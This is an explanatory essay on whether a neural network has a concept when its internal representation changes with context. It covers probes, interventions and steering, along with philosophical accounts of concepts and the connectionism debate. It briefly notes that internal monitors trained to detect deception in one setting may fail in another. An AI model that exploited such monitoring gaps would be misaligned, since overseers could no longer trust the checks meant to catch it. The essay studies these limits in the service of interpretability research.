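# Does a network have a concept if its representation of that concept changes with context?

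## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple computing units. It learns its rules from examples, as training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs are right. Suppose a network trained on photographs of buildings produces one internal pattern for a door in a Gothic church and a different one for a door in a modern office. Does it have the concept of a door, or only a collection of signals, each of which occurs with doors in some setting? The answer matters to people who want to monitor AI systems, because a detector that picks up the internal signs of deception in one setting may miss deception in another.

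Interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside networks, has a working definition of a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as a reusable unit of information that one can identify "across different instances or contexts". The survey adds that identifying a concept may itself take context, because only the rest of the sentence shows whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river. But once the meaning is clear, it should be the same each time. The definition doesn't specify what has to stay the same. It could be the pattern of activity, what the network goes on to do with that pattern, or merely the label that a researcher attaches to each instance.

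### Activations, directions and features

For each input, a unit takes on a number called its *activation*. The word also refers to the list of these numbers across many units. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and hangars. The network was trained without any label for airplanes, but one unit, number 150, reached its highest activations mostly on airplanes. The researchers could tell airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy by checking whether the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

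Such a unit is a *feature*, a unit or combination of units whose activity researchers have matched to a property they can describe. The match is often loose. The regions where unit 150 was most active overlapped with the regions airplanes occupied by only 9 percent of their combined area. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that researchers in this line of work accept a match at 4 percent, and finds even 30 percent unimpressive. Before calling something a feature, Barez and colleagues also require that changing it changes what the network does in connection with the property.

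Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for *directions*. A direction is a fixed weighting of many units that gives each input one score. For example, three units might have activations of 4, 1 and 2 on a photograph of a church door, and 1, 1 and 0 on a photograph of a blank wall. The weights 1, 0 and 0.5 give the door a score of 5 and the wall a score of 1. If doors in general score high and other things score low, that weighting is a door direction. Many properties behave roughly like this inside language models, but Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

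*Representation*, the broader term, means a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that later processing uses. One of the two standard tools tests whether the pattern carries the information, and the other tests whether later processing uses the pattern.

### Probes and interventions

To build a *probe* for doors, a researcher runs photographs with and without doors through the network, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier on them to predict which photographs contain a door. Training the classifier doesn't change the network. High accuracy on new photographs means that the activations carry the information in a form the classifier can use. If the training photographs all show churches and the new ones all show offices, the evaluation is a *transfer test*, which measures whether the signal that marks doors in churches also marks them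 in offices.

In an *intervention*, a researcher changes a network's activations and observes what the network does. In the scene network, Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to zero. The four units out of 512 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5 percent, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Researchers can also add activity. They call it *steering* when they push activations along a direction to change behaviour, for instance to make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse a request.

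### What varies when a representation "varies with context"

*Context* is everything in the input other than the thing represented, such as the building around a door or the conversation before a sentence. The claim that a representation varies with context can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

It can mean that the internal pattern varies while the concept stays the same. This is the door case described above, and it is normal in language models. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* that changing the prompt moves each word's pattern in its own direction and by its own amount. A representation is *context-entangled* when its form for one property depends on which other properties are present. It is *invariant* when it stays the same as long as the concept stays the same.

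The pattern can also stay constant while its effect varies. Bau and colleagues switched on the same twenty "door" units, at the same strength, at different places in an image generator's pictures. On buildings, this produced doors that suited the building, and on a tree it produced no door. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that steering a language model with the same push can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

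Finally, what the pattern stands for can vary. Bolukbasi and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) read the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the sentences from one dataset suggested a clear interpretation, those from another dataset suggested a different one, and those from a collection of books suggested a third. They concluded that a direction may track a concept within one dataset without tracking it in general.

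These facts bear on the door question differently. A varying pattern is not evidence against a concept until we know how the rest of the network uses it. A varying effect may even be evidence for the concept, since knowing what doors are includes knowing that they don't belong on trees. A change in what the pattern stands for is more damaging, because it means the label "door" was only right in some contexts. The signal is then a *correlate*, which accompanies the concept in those contexts but may not in others. In practice, a changed effect and a changed meaning can be hard to tell apart. If a direction that researchers labelled "factual" begins to push answers the other way, the steering result alone does not show whether its meaning has changed or the same meaning has a different effect in new circumstances.

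### Three arrangements

If the network's internal pattern for a door differs between the church and the office, the rest of the network could still be organized in very different ways.

In the simplest arrangement, the two patterns share a component. The Gothic door produces a door component plus a Gothic component, and the office door produces the same door component plus a modern one. Such a representation is *factorised*, meaning that each property adds the same component whatever else is present. A probe that uses the door component to detect doors in churches should also work in offices.

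At the other extreme, the patterns share nothing, and no later step in the network treats them as cases of one thing. The church-door signal raises the network's score for "church", and the office-door signal raises its score for "office". A person labelling the units could still file both under "door", but that grouping would come from the person. It is hard to see what would justify crediting this network with the concept.

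In between, the patterns differ but later processing treats them alike. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, describes circuits in image networks that combine visual features using simple "this or that" logic. It reports that these networks tend to detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then unite the two. A network could handle doors similarly, with one detector for each style of building and a later stage that responds the same way to any of them.

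This in-between arrangement is the hard case because the evidence conflicts. At the layer where the patterns differ, a transfer test from churches to offices fails, but after that layer the network handles doors the same way in both settings. Someone who thinks a concept is a single reusable item inside the system will answer no because the transfer failed, while someone who thinks having a concept depends on what the system can do will answer yes because of the later behaviour. This dispute about concepts long predates neural networks.

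The dog example is a mild version of the problem because its two streams merge, so a researcher can find a common dog signal in a later layer. The problem is harder if the streams never merge and the network reaches the same outputs by parallel routes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) allow for this possibility in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that an explanation can stay stable at the level of the computation while the components change, and they cite evidence that some algorithms in language models stay fairly consistent across training and model size even though different components carry them out.

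A sceptic could fairly reply that a long enough list of special cases would also produce the right outputs for every style of building on the list. Testing the network on an entrance in a style that training never covered, such as an igloo's, would help to distinguish a concept from a list, because the list would have no entry for it. "Treated alike" is also a matter of degree. Both patterns might lead the network to print the word "door", while only the church pattern leads it to predict a room on the other side. Experiments can measure how much common treatment there is, but they cannot settle by themselves how much is enough for a concept.

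### What a successful probe leaves open

An ordinary probe does not distinguish these arrangements. If a researcher trains the probe on a mixture of churches and offices, it can put weight on both the church-door signal and the office-door signal. It can then score well whether or not the two signals are related inside the network.

A more basic limit is that information about a thing can be present without a concept of it. The pixels of a photograph carry the information that there is a door in it, but nobody supposes that the photograph has a concept of a door. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) makes the corresponding point about image generators. An inner layer of a generator holds everything the later layers need to draw the picture, so it must contain information about any visible object, and the open question is how it encodes that information. A probe with enough computing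 power may work out for itself whether an object is present instead of reading this from the layer.

For that reason, Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a check they credit to Hewitt and Liang. The researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scored 95 percent on doors and 90 percent on random labels would show very little about whether the network represents doors.

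Even a simple probe may detect the wrong property. Freiesleben gives the example of a probe for basketballs, trained on pictures in which basketballs are the only orange things. The probe's direction may well represent the color orange rather than basketballs.

Good probe accuracy does not show how a network does its task, although researchers have sometimes taken it to, as Belinkov notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that the later layers could exploit, and argues that a carefully chosen probe can establish both. That is a reasonable defence of probing, but a network may still ignore information it could exploit. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes reliably recovered a linguistic property from language models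 even when the models could not use that property to perform their task.

To show use, the researcher has to intervene. One method removes whatever the probe was reading. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* the list of weights that make up the probe's direction, the altered activations are

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. For the church door above, *h*·*w* is 5 and *w*·*w* is 1.25, so the method subtracts four times the weights and turns 4, 1, 2 into 0, 1, 0. The blank wall becomes 0.2, 1, −0.4. Both now score zero on the door direction. The two lists still differ, however, so a different probe might yet tell them apart, and so might the network.

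If the network's performance drops after such a removal, the information mattered. If it does not drop, we can conclude little, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else. An intervention can also show that a component makes a difference without showing what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream.

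Finally, a network can use information about something without having a concept of it. Freiesleben mentions image classifiers that may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The snow signal carries information about which animal is in the picture, at least in those pictures, and an intervention would confirm that the network relies on it, but it is still a signal for snow. Freiesleben holds that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when instances of the concept are present and plays the concept's role in the prediction, so that manipulating the part changes or removes that role. A door signal that meets this standard in churches could fail it in offices. The philosopher Florian Boge, whose position Freiesleben summarises, argues that networks do not learn concepts at all. He thinks they develop "functional concept proxies", which play a concept's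 role in inference in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts.

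## What philosophers say it takes to have a concept

Philosophers and psychologists use the word "concept" for two different things, and the door question may have a different answer for each. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses *concept* for a mental representation that refers to something in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate thought. It uses *conception* for the information the thinker uses to recognise the thing and reason about it. Someone who wants to hunt birds and someone who wants to keep them as pets draw on different information, but they may well use the same concept of a bird.

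If the network's information about doors is all that differs between churches and offices, its position resembles theirs. If it has no door representation common to both settings, its position is worse, because nothing connects the two sets of information. Either case could produce a change in the activation pattern.

The encyclopedia also doesn't count every representation that sorts things into categories as a concept. English speakers hear the sounds /r/ and /l/ as categorically different, but they can do this without being able to think about /r/. A unit that responded to all doors and nothing else might be like that. It would sort photographs perfectly, but to decide whether the network had the concept of a door, we would still need to know what it could do with the result.

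### The Generality Constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the *Generality Constraint*, a condition that thoughts must meet if they have concepts as parts. Someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, anyone who can think that the church is old and the office is new can also think that the church is new and the office is old, though they don't have to believe it. Evans's reason was that thinking of the church as old uses two separate abilities, one for thinking about the church and one for thinking of things as old. If a creature could think of the church as old but could not think of anything else as old, we would have no reason to divide its thought into two parts.

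If the door network can represent that the church has a door and that the office has a window, it must also be able to represent a church with a window and an office with a door. A network with four unrelated signals, one for each combination, could produce all four representations. It would still fail, because it wouldn't use the same ability to represent a door in both buildings. An igloo with a door would show this, since the network would need another signal for the new pair.

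So the factorised arrangement passes, and the arrangement in which the two door signals never meet fails. A network in which two different patterns feed a common later stage can also pass, provided that the output of that stage is what combines with everything else. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp stresses that the constraint concerns the range of things a thinker can represent, and does not require the representations themselves to have fixed, recombinable parts. An entangled pattern at one layer therefore does not count against the network if the network can represent the right range of things.

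The constraint is weaker or stronger depending on what "can" means. Camp points out that an animal able to represent a green fruit and a blue bug may be able to represent a blue fruit only while looking at one. Such an animal meets only the weak version. A thinker meets the strong version by forming the new combination with nothing of the kind in view. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) includes this independence from the stimulus in a deliberately modest notion of a concept. An image classifier meets only the weak version, since it represents an office door only when someone shows it a picture. A language model comes closer to the strong version, because it can continue a story with a door that the prompt never mentioned.

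Philosophers also disagree about whether the constraint covers absurd combinations. Evans exempted cases in which the predicate belongs to the wrong category for the subject, so nobody fails the test by being unable to think that Caesar is a prime number. Some philosophers hold that "Caesar is a prime number" has no meaning, so there is no thought to have. Camp would drop the exemption. The sentence has consequences (if it were true, a number would have crossed the Rubicon), and listeners use such consequences to interpret metaphors like Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow". She sees no good reason to deny that a sentence with consequences can be true or false. Lack of meaning is also only one possible explanation of what is wrong with these sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* lists syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations.

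This dispute matters little for the door example, because a door in a tree trunk is unusual but not a category mistake. Even Evans's restricted version requires a system with the concepts of a door and a tree to be able to represent a door in a tree trunk. The image generator that drew no door on a tree when researchers switched on its door units may lack this ability. Or it may represent the combination but have learned not to draw it, much as a person can entertain a thought without accepting it. Camp and her opponents would disagree about a sentence such as "the door is a prime number". If a language model can work out what would follow from that sentence, Camp can treat this as evidence that the model has the concepts, while her opponents would say that the sentence has no consequences to work out.

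### Fodor's five conditions

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher known for the view that people think in an inner language, set out five conditions in *Concepts* (1998) that he believed any theory of concepts must respect. Experimenters have since drawn on them for tests of networks. First, concepts are particular things in the mind that can cause other mental events and result from them. Second, they are categories, which people apply to things in the world and sometimes misapply. Third, they are compositional, meaning that they combine into thoughts and more complex concepts whose content comes from the contents of their parts. Fourth, people learn many of them. Fifth, they are public, meaning that different people can have the same one.

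The door network easily meets some of these conditions. It learned its door patterns from examples, and an intervention can show that they cause later activity. It also sorts things, and it can apparently make mistakes, for instance by responding to a door painted on a wall. But that response is a mistake only if the pattern stands for doors and not for door-like shapes. Publicity is harder to meet, because Fodor required two thinkers to share the same content, not merely similar content.

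Context-entangled patterns are mainly a threat to compositionality. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, explains why many philosophers want the parts of thoughts to stay constant. From "all tables are wooden" and "this is a table", one can infer "this is wooden". If the concept of a table differed between the premises, the conclusion would not follow. One could test the network for this kind of constancy by training it further, using only churches, to treat doors with red signs as locked. If it then treats office doors with red signs as locked, something about doors has carried over from churches to offices. If it does not, its signals for church doors and office doors may function like two different words.

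Fodor's condition applies to content, and the physical pattern may vary. The word "door" makes the same contribution to a sentence in two typefaces, because readers treat both sets of marks as the same word. Similarly, two patterns in a network could be forms of one concept if later processing treated them as the same. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky thought that a network's pattern for coffee could depend on context, such as the cup holding the coffee. He and Fodor argued for years over whether parts that vary in this way can do what thought requires. Löhr allows that ordinary minds may not always meet the strict standard. People may coordinate well enough in conversation without having exactly the same concepts.

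Fodor argued that similarity of content presupposes identity of content, because two contents can only be similar in some respect, and that respect has to be the same for both. His argument would count against relaxing the standard to require only that the church-door and office-door patterns be similar. Edmund Husserl had raised a related problem for the view that general ideas come from noticing resemblances. A red triangle resembles a red square in color and a green triangle in shape, so finding a resemblance doesn't tell us which general idea it belongs to.

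The objection is a good warning about measuring overlap between two patterns in a network, because the common part might stand for a door, a rectangle or a vertical edge. It is less convincing as a proof that networks cannot have concepts. Training that rewards a network for treating doors alike can make one kind of similarity matter more than others, and the network does not need to have a concept of that similarity beforehand.

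### Prototypes, exemplars and abilities

Fodor was asking what thoughts consist of, whereas psychologists have mostly asked how people decide what belongs to a category. Their answers make it easier to say that a network has a concept even if its patterns vary. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch proposed that people compare a thing with a *prototype*, a set of properties that members of the category typically have. A penguin has enough of the typical properties of birds to count as one, but people take longer to recognise atypical birds and make more mistakes with them. Exemplar theories hold that people compare the thing with particular members they remember.

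The two theories usually come with different ways of calculating similarity, which can change which of two things counts as the better match. Suppose someone remembers three doors: a wooden arched door with a handle, a plain wooden door with no handle, and a plain glass door with a handle. They then see an exact match for the arched door and a plain wooden door with a handle. Counting matches on material, handle and shape, the new arched door scores 3, 1 and 1 against the remembered doors, for a total of 5, and the plain one scores 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 6. This is a *linear* measure, the usual kind in prototype models, and it gives the more typical door the higher score. A simple exemplar model might instead start at 1 for each remembered door and multiply by 0.2 for each mismatch. The plain door then gets 0.2 three times, or 0.6, while the arched door gets 1 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.08, because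 this measure gives one exact match more weight than three partial ones.

A door direction works much like a prototype because both add up weighted evidence in the same way for every input, so the factorised network has something like a prototype of a door. A network that compares church doors with remembered church doors, and office doors with remembered office doors, looks more like an exemplar model. It can have the concept without any pattern common to the two settings, as long as both comparisons contribute to the same judgement. If they never do, even an exemplar theorist has no reason to say that the network has a single category.

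Fodor thought prototypes could not be concepts because they do not combine properly. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so combining the prototypes for "pet" and "fish" does not produce the prototype for "pet fish". Other psychologists objected that similarity leaves out what people know about causes. Children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat. A bricked-up door or a door painted on a wall poses a similar problem for a network that relies on appearance. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers gradually accepted that people use prototypes, exemplars and causal knowledge, sometimes for the same category on different occasions.

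On other accounts, having a concept means being able to do certain things. For Freiesleben, these are deciding fairly competently whether the concept applies and performing the tasks that go with it. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult problems she has never seen. She may do this for positive numbers and fail with negative ones, so having a concept comes in degrees. On this view, the door network could have a fairly good grasp of doors in churches and a poor one elsewhere, and a yes-or-no question about whether it has the concept would be too crude.

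Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, whose account Boge adopts in part, set a minimum for the abilities a concept requires. They draw on Irene Pepperberg's work with a parrot called Alex, who answered questions about whether objects were the same or different in color, shape or type, including objects he had not met before. Newen and Bartels conclude that having one concept requires having a few related concepts. To have the concept of red, a creature must also have a concept of a contrasting color and at least two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colors. By the same standard, to have the concept of a door, a network would at least have to tell doors from windows, tell Gothic from modern, and combine the two distinctions correctly in new buildings. It could do all this with a different internal pattern in every building, and on this account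 the variation would not matter.

### Whether human concepts stay the same

People themselves may not meet the demand for a stable concept. Casasanto and Lupyan suggest in *Ad hoc cognition* (2011) that people may construct every concept afresh each time they use it, so that "no idea is ever the same twice", and they argued for this view in a 2015 chapter. They extend Lawrence Barsalou's observation that people who are moving house readily put together a category, such as things to sell at a garage sale, that they did not have ready in memory. On the extended view, the word "door" also produces a slightly different concept each time, depending on the physical, social and linguistic surroundings. The proposal still has supporters, including Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, who use it in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (2026) to reinterpret research on how language affects thought.

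Some of the evidence that concepts change with context comes from the brain, where "Kick the ball" activates the motor system more than "Do not kick the ball" does. Defenders of stable concepts reply that "kick" means the same in both. The Psychonomic Society's *#symbodiment should be #symbodimeaning* asks how they know. Answering that negation simply works this way would be circular, and pointing out that the word is the same assumes that words determine concepts.

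That is a fair challenge, but the brain data don't establish the opposite view either. The motor activity may be part of the conception, the information that comes to mind, while the concept stays the same. Patients who have lost motor abilities can still name pictures of tools and say what the tools are for, which suggests that at least some of this activity is unnecessary. *Abstract concepts, compositionality, and the contextualism-invariantism debate* argues that both sides have drawn conclusions from a mistaken picture of the two theories, and that the current way of studying stability will not bring agreement.

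In *Doing without Concepts* (2009; summarized in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*), the philosopher Edouard Machery defines a concept as a body of knowledge about a thing that people keep in long-term memory and use by default in most of their higher thinking about it. "By default" means immediately and whatever the context. He counts everything else they know about the thing as background knowledge. Machery holds that people's behavior is too regular to explain without such a context-independent core, and that psychologists use "concept" in this sense.

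Machery's view supports the idea of a single door concept less than it first seems to. He thinks people have at least three kinds of default knowledge about a category (prototypes, exemplars and theories) and that these can conflict. For example, people count tomatoes as vegetables in one setting, but as fruit in another where theoretical knowledge comes to mind. He concludes that psychologists should drop the word "concept". On his view, we should ask whether the network has a prototype of doors, a set of exemplars or a theory, and expect a separate answer for each, instead of asking whether it has the concept of a door.

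Löhr rejects the requirement that the knowledge in a concept be the same in every context. People would behave just as regularly if the belief that dogs bark were merely available in most situations. Such a belief helps someone recognise a dog only if it comes to mind at the right moment, and a false belief would do no harm if memory always suppressed it. Löhr holds that information belongs to one concept because of how it is connected in memory. When people stop to think about tomatoes, they notice the conflict between treating them as fruit and as vegetables, and correct it by concluding that tomatoes are fruit that shops keep with the vegetables. What people know about gold is not connected in this way to what they know about water, so the two belong to different concepts.

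This means we can check whether a network with two door patterns ever brings together conflicting information about church doors and office doors and resolves the conflict. A language model that writes out intermediate steps has an opportunity to do so, but a classifier that labels a photograph in one pass has very little, even if its labels are excellent.

*Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* allows more variation than Löhr does. It holds that people have several concepts referring to the same category, each linking different kinds of information, and that context strongly affects which information they use. A door network might then have two concepts of a door, much as Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus without knowing that both referred to the same planet. But the signal the network uses in churches would have to refer to doors in general, even if the network uses it only there.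 If the signal refers only to a tall arched panel in a stone wall, the network has no concept of a door on this view either.

### What follows if people vary too

People have concepts. If Casasanto and Lupyan are right that those concepts depend on context, then context-dependence cannot show that a network lacks concepts. That would be a further reason not to count a varying pattern by itself against a network.

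Even if people's concepts vary with context, it does not follow that the network has the concept. The argument may also use "concept" in two senses. If a concept is the information that comes to mind, nearly everyone agrees that people's concepts vary. But people can apply that varying information to one subject, and whether the network can do so is in dispute. If a concept is the representation that enters into thoughts, the claim that people's concepts vary is itself controversial. Anyone who accepts it must explain how people can reason from "all tables are wooden" to a conclusion about this table. Perhaps the concepts overlap enough, or perhaps people coordinate them in some other way. A defender of the network must then show that something in the network serves the same function.

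The kind of failure also matters. Freiesleben describes an image classifier that labels a panda a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. He argues that a classifier with a proper grasp of these animals would give the panda's shape more weight than a slightly gibbon-like texture. People are inconsistent about tomatoes, but they can generally say what went wrong and correct it. The comparison with people therefore supports saying that a network has a concept if its patterns vary but its judgements and inferences stay consistent, but it gives little support if the network loses its competence when the building changes.

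### What philosophers have concluded about networks

Philosophers who write about networks disagree partly because they start from different accounts of concepts. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, starts from an undemanding account, on which having a concept is a matter of having certain abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. Räz separates a concept's *extension*, the things that fall under it, from its *meaning*, which for a network includes relations such as cats being animals and usually having fur. A network shows that it has the extension through its activation patterns. It shows some grasp of the meaning if it uses one learned property for several purposes, as when a scene classifier uses airplanes to recognise both hangars and airfields. Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn such relations.

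The door network may well have the concept by this standard, but this is hard to establish. The examples that researchers collect can fit several meanings, as with the orange basketballs. Räz notes that where we see a plane, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Methods that choose the best match from a fixed list can also fail because the right description may not be on the list. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial images, in which researchers can separate properties that normally occur together. For church doors, these images could show arched panels that are not doors, and doors without arches.

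Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would not work if it had learned only accidental features of its first training set. But he finds the evidence for concepts in single units weak. In one image network, as many as 37 different units matched "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset matched any unit. In follow-up work on removing units, the average loss for an affected class was about 8 percent, although it reached 50 percent in one extreme case. Other researchers trained networks with a penalty that discouraged units from specialising in particular classes, and found that performance could improve.

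These findings are stronger evidence against the theory that each concept is a single unit than against networks having concepts. We would expect small losses if a concept is spread over many units, as the recognition of ski resorts was in the scene network. If researchers find no door unit, or find different ones in churches and offices, the network may still have the concept of a door in a distributed form. To find out, they would need to compare what whole patterns of units do.

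Boge requires only that concepts be fairly stable, open to revision, and at least minimally meaningful, and that they explain what their owner can do. Even so, he credits networks only with functional concept proxies. A proxy, which he defines relative to a set of tasks *T*, plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in *T* but fails to do so in some task outside *T*. For example, if *T* consists of recognising doors in churches and offices, and a network's signals work for those tasks but fail on igloos, the signals are proxies. Boge says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably also has a proxy, for "person", because its designers built it in. He thinks modern networks are special because they develop such proxies on their own.

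Boge gives two main reasons for denying that networks have genuine concepts. The first is that concepts can be enriched. A biology student may begin with little more than the word "epigenetics" and later connect it with cell structure, diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network can do this when it is trained only to minimise a single measure of error. That argument is weaker now that developers train language models in several stages with different objectives. Boge himself also expected that systems with several kinds of input could make talk of concepts much more defensible.

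Boge's second reason comes from the image generator that Bau and colleagues studied. Some of its units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those units off. A person would never learn that smudges belong with beds. Boge argues that if the network treats smudges as just as meaningful as beds, we should doubt that anything is meaningful to it, and that learned correlations between pixels better explain its pictures. He finds it contrived to reply that the network has simply acquired a concept of a greyish-violet smudge.

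A better reply is that the smudges may be faults of execution. If someone's hand shakes while they sketch a bed, the drawing doesn't show that they connect beds with wobbly lines. Researchers could switch off the smudge units and get better bedrooms, which suggests that the smudges were separable from whatever produced the beds. Boge's definition also makes the line between a concept and a proxy very sharp. The child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones succeeds in one set of tasks and fails outside it. If her partial grasp of addition still counts as a concept, then failure on igloos is not enough to show that the network has only a proxy for doors.

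Patrick Butlin argues that a representation's function is to carry information that helps a system succeed at what it is for, so its content depends on what counts as success. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue texts, so Butlin concludes that it could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself. A chatbot built to diagnose patients would be different, because its success would depend on whether the patient really has a rash. In his view, using a text predictor to answer medical questions does not change what it represents, because that use did not shape it.

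One can accept the link between content and function and still question the verdict on GPT-3, because representing things might be a good way to predict what people write about them. Butlin replies that the statistics of word sequences explain the model's correct answers equally well, and that the model can be expected to repeat common misconceptions. But a system that represented the facts and had learned what people mistakenly write would repeat them too. By Butlin's reasoning, later chatbots are more likely to represent things, because their training includes tasks such as writing programs that have to work. The same reasoning suggests that if the building classifier uses one signal only to identify churches and the other only to identify offices, each may represent a mark of its kind of building, and neither may represent doors as such.

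Butlin is more generous about what it takes to share a concept, relying on a view called *social externalism*. On this view, a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong about arthritis, which affects only joints, but he still has the concept because he uses the word as part of a community and would accept correction from a doctor. Butlin argues that a chatbot with suitable functions can acquire concepts in the same way, if it is disposed to change how it uses a word to match expert usage. A chatbot that called a ship's hatch a door, and stopped when a sailor corrected it, could have our concept of a door even if its information about doors was very patchy. So a chatbot could have a concept without any constant internal sign of it. For example, it could satisfy Butlin's conditions for the concept of deception even if a probe trained to find that concept in one setting failed in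 another.

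## The dispute over context-dependent parts of thoughts

From 1987 to 1997, cognitive scientists and philosophers argued about whether a concept must have the same form in every thought that contains it. The argument concerned *connectionism*, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units, and the best-known example in the argument was a cup of coffee.

### Why thoughts come in families

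Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this feature of thought *systematicity* and challenged connectionists to explain it. Systematicity resembles Evans's Generality Constraint, but Evans was stating a requirement for having concepts, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn took systematicity to be a fact about minds that any theory of the mind has to explain.

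Their own explanation was that people think in an inner language. Someone who can think that John loves the girl has symbols for John, for loving and for the girl, and a rule that lets any name stand on either side of the verb. Those symbols and that rule are enough to produce the thought that the girl loves John. The symbol for John also means the same thing in both thoughts, which is the compositionality that Fodor later listed among his five conditions. Connectionists called this the *classical* view. The rule is as necessary as the symbols, since a system that allowed "John" only before a verb would have the right symbols but not be systematic.

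A network with one unit for each concept can't represent who loves whom. Chalmers (1993) explains in *Connectionism and compositionality* that such a network switches on its units for John, loving and the girl to represent the thought that John loves the girl, and switches on the same three units for the thought that the girl loves John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists faced a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts, connectionists cannot use it to explain systematicity. If the representations do have parts, and the network's processing responds to how the parts fit together, then the network is a symbol system running on simple units, much as a program can run on many kinds of hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to such networks, but thought psychologists would learn nothing new about thinking from them.

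### Smolensky's cup of coffee

Smolensky replied that a network can have parts of another sort if each concept is a pattern over many units. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) finds these parts with a procedure he credits to his opponent Pylyshyn, who suggested it in a 1984 debate. The procedure gets the pattern for coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee.

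Smolensky imagines a crude network in which each unit stands for a simple feature. When the network represents a cup with coffee, the active units include those for

- an upright container with a handle
- a hot liquid
- a burnt odor
- a brown liquid with a flat top surface
- a brown liquid with curved sides and a curved bottom
- a brown liquid touching porcelain.

An empty cup is still an upright container with a handle, so the subtraction removes that feature and leaves the other five. Those five represent coffee, but only what Smolensky calls "coffee in the context of cup". The curved sides come from the shape of the cup, and the contact with porcelain is a relation between the coffee and the cup.

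One could just as well start with a can, a tree or a man, and Smolensky says each would leave quite a different pattern. He doesn't list the features, but a can of ground coffee might leave small solid pieces, a dry brown surface and a burnt odor, and a coffee tree might leave small solid pieces and a red skin. The can's pattern would then share one feature with the cup's and another with the tree's, while the cup's and the tree's would share none. Smolensky calls the relation between such patterns a "family resemblance". The network has a pattern for coffee in each setting, but no single pattern across all of them. The context of a symbol in a sentence consists of the symbols around it, whereas context in this kind of network changes the symbol internally.

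The same subtraction can test whether a representation of doors is factorised. If a door adds the same component in every building, subtracting the representation of a church without a door from that of the same church with one should give the same result as doing this for an office. The representation of coffee in Smolensky's example would fail this test because it changes with context.

He thought this did little harm. He argued that the similarities between the coffee patterns directly cause the similarities in their later processing, so patterns that are approximately the same can function almost like identical symbols. The example provides no evidence for this claim about how networks behave. Similarity also can't be the full explanation if the family is as loose as the one above, because the patterns for the cup and the tree have nothing in common that could make later processing treat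 them alike. Some later stage would have to connect them, as happens with left-facing and right-facing dogs in image networks.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also criticized Smolensky's approach because theorists who believed in symbols had long broken down speech sounds, visual objects and word meanings into finer features. Features below the level of concepts therefore don't favor either side.

### What makes something a part

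Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991), first published in 1990. They restated the dilemma and asked whether his patterns could avoid it. The answer depended largely on what they meant by a part. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their stipulation that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an instance of it. Written sentences meet this condition, because nobody can write "John loves the girl" without writing "John".

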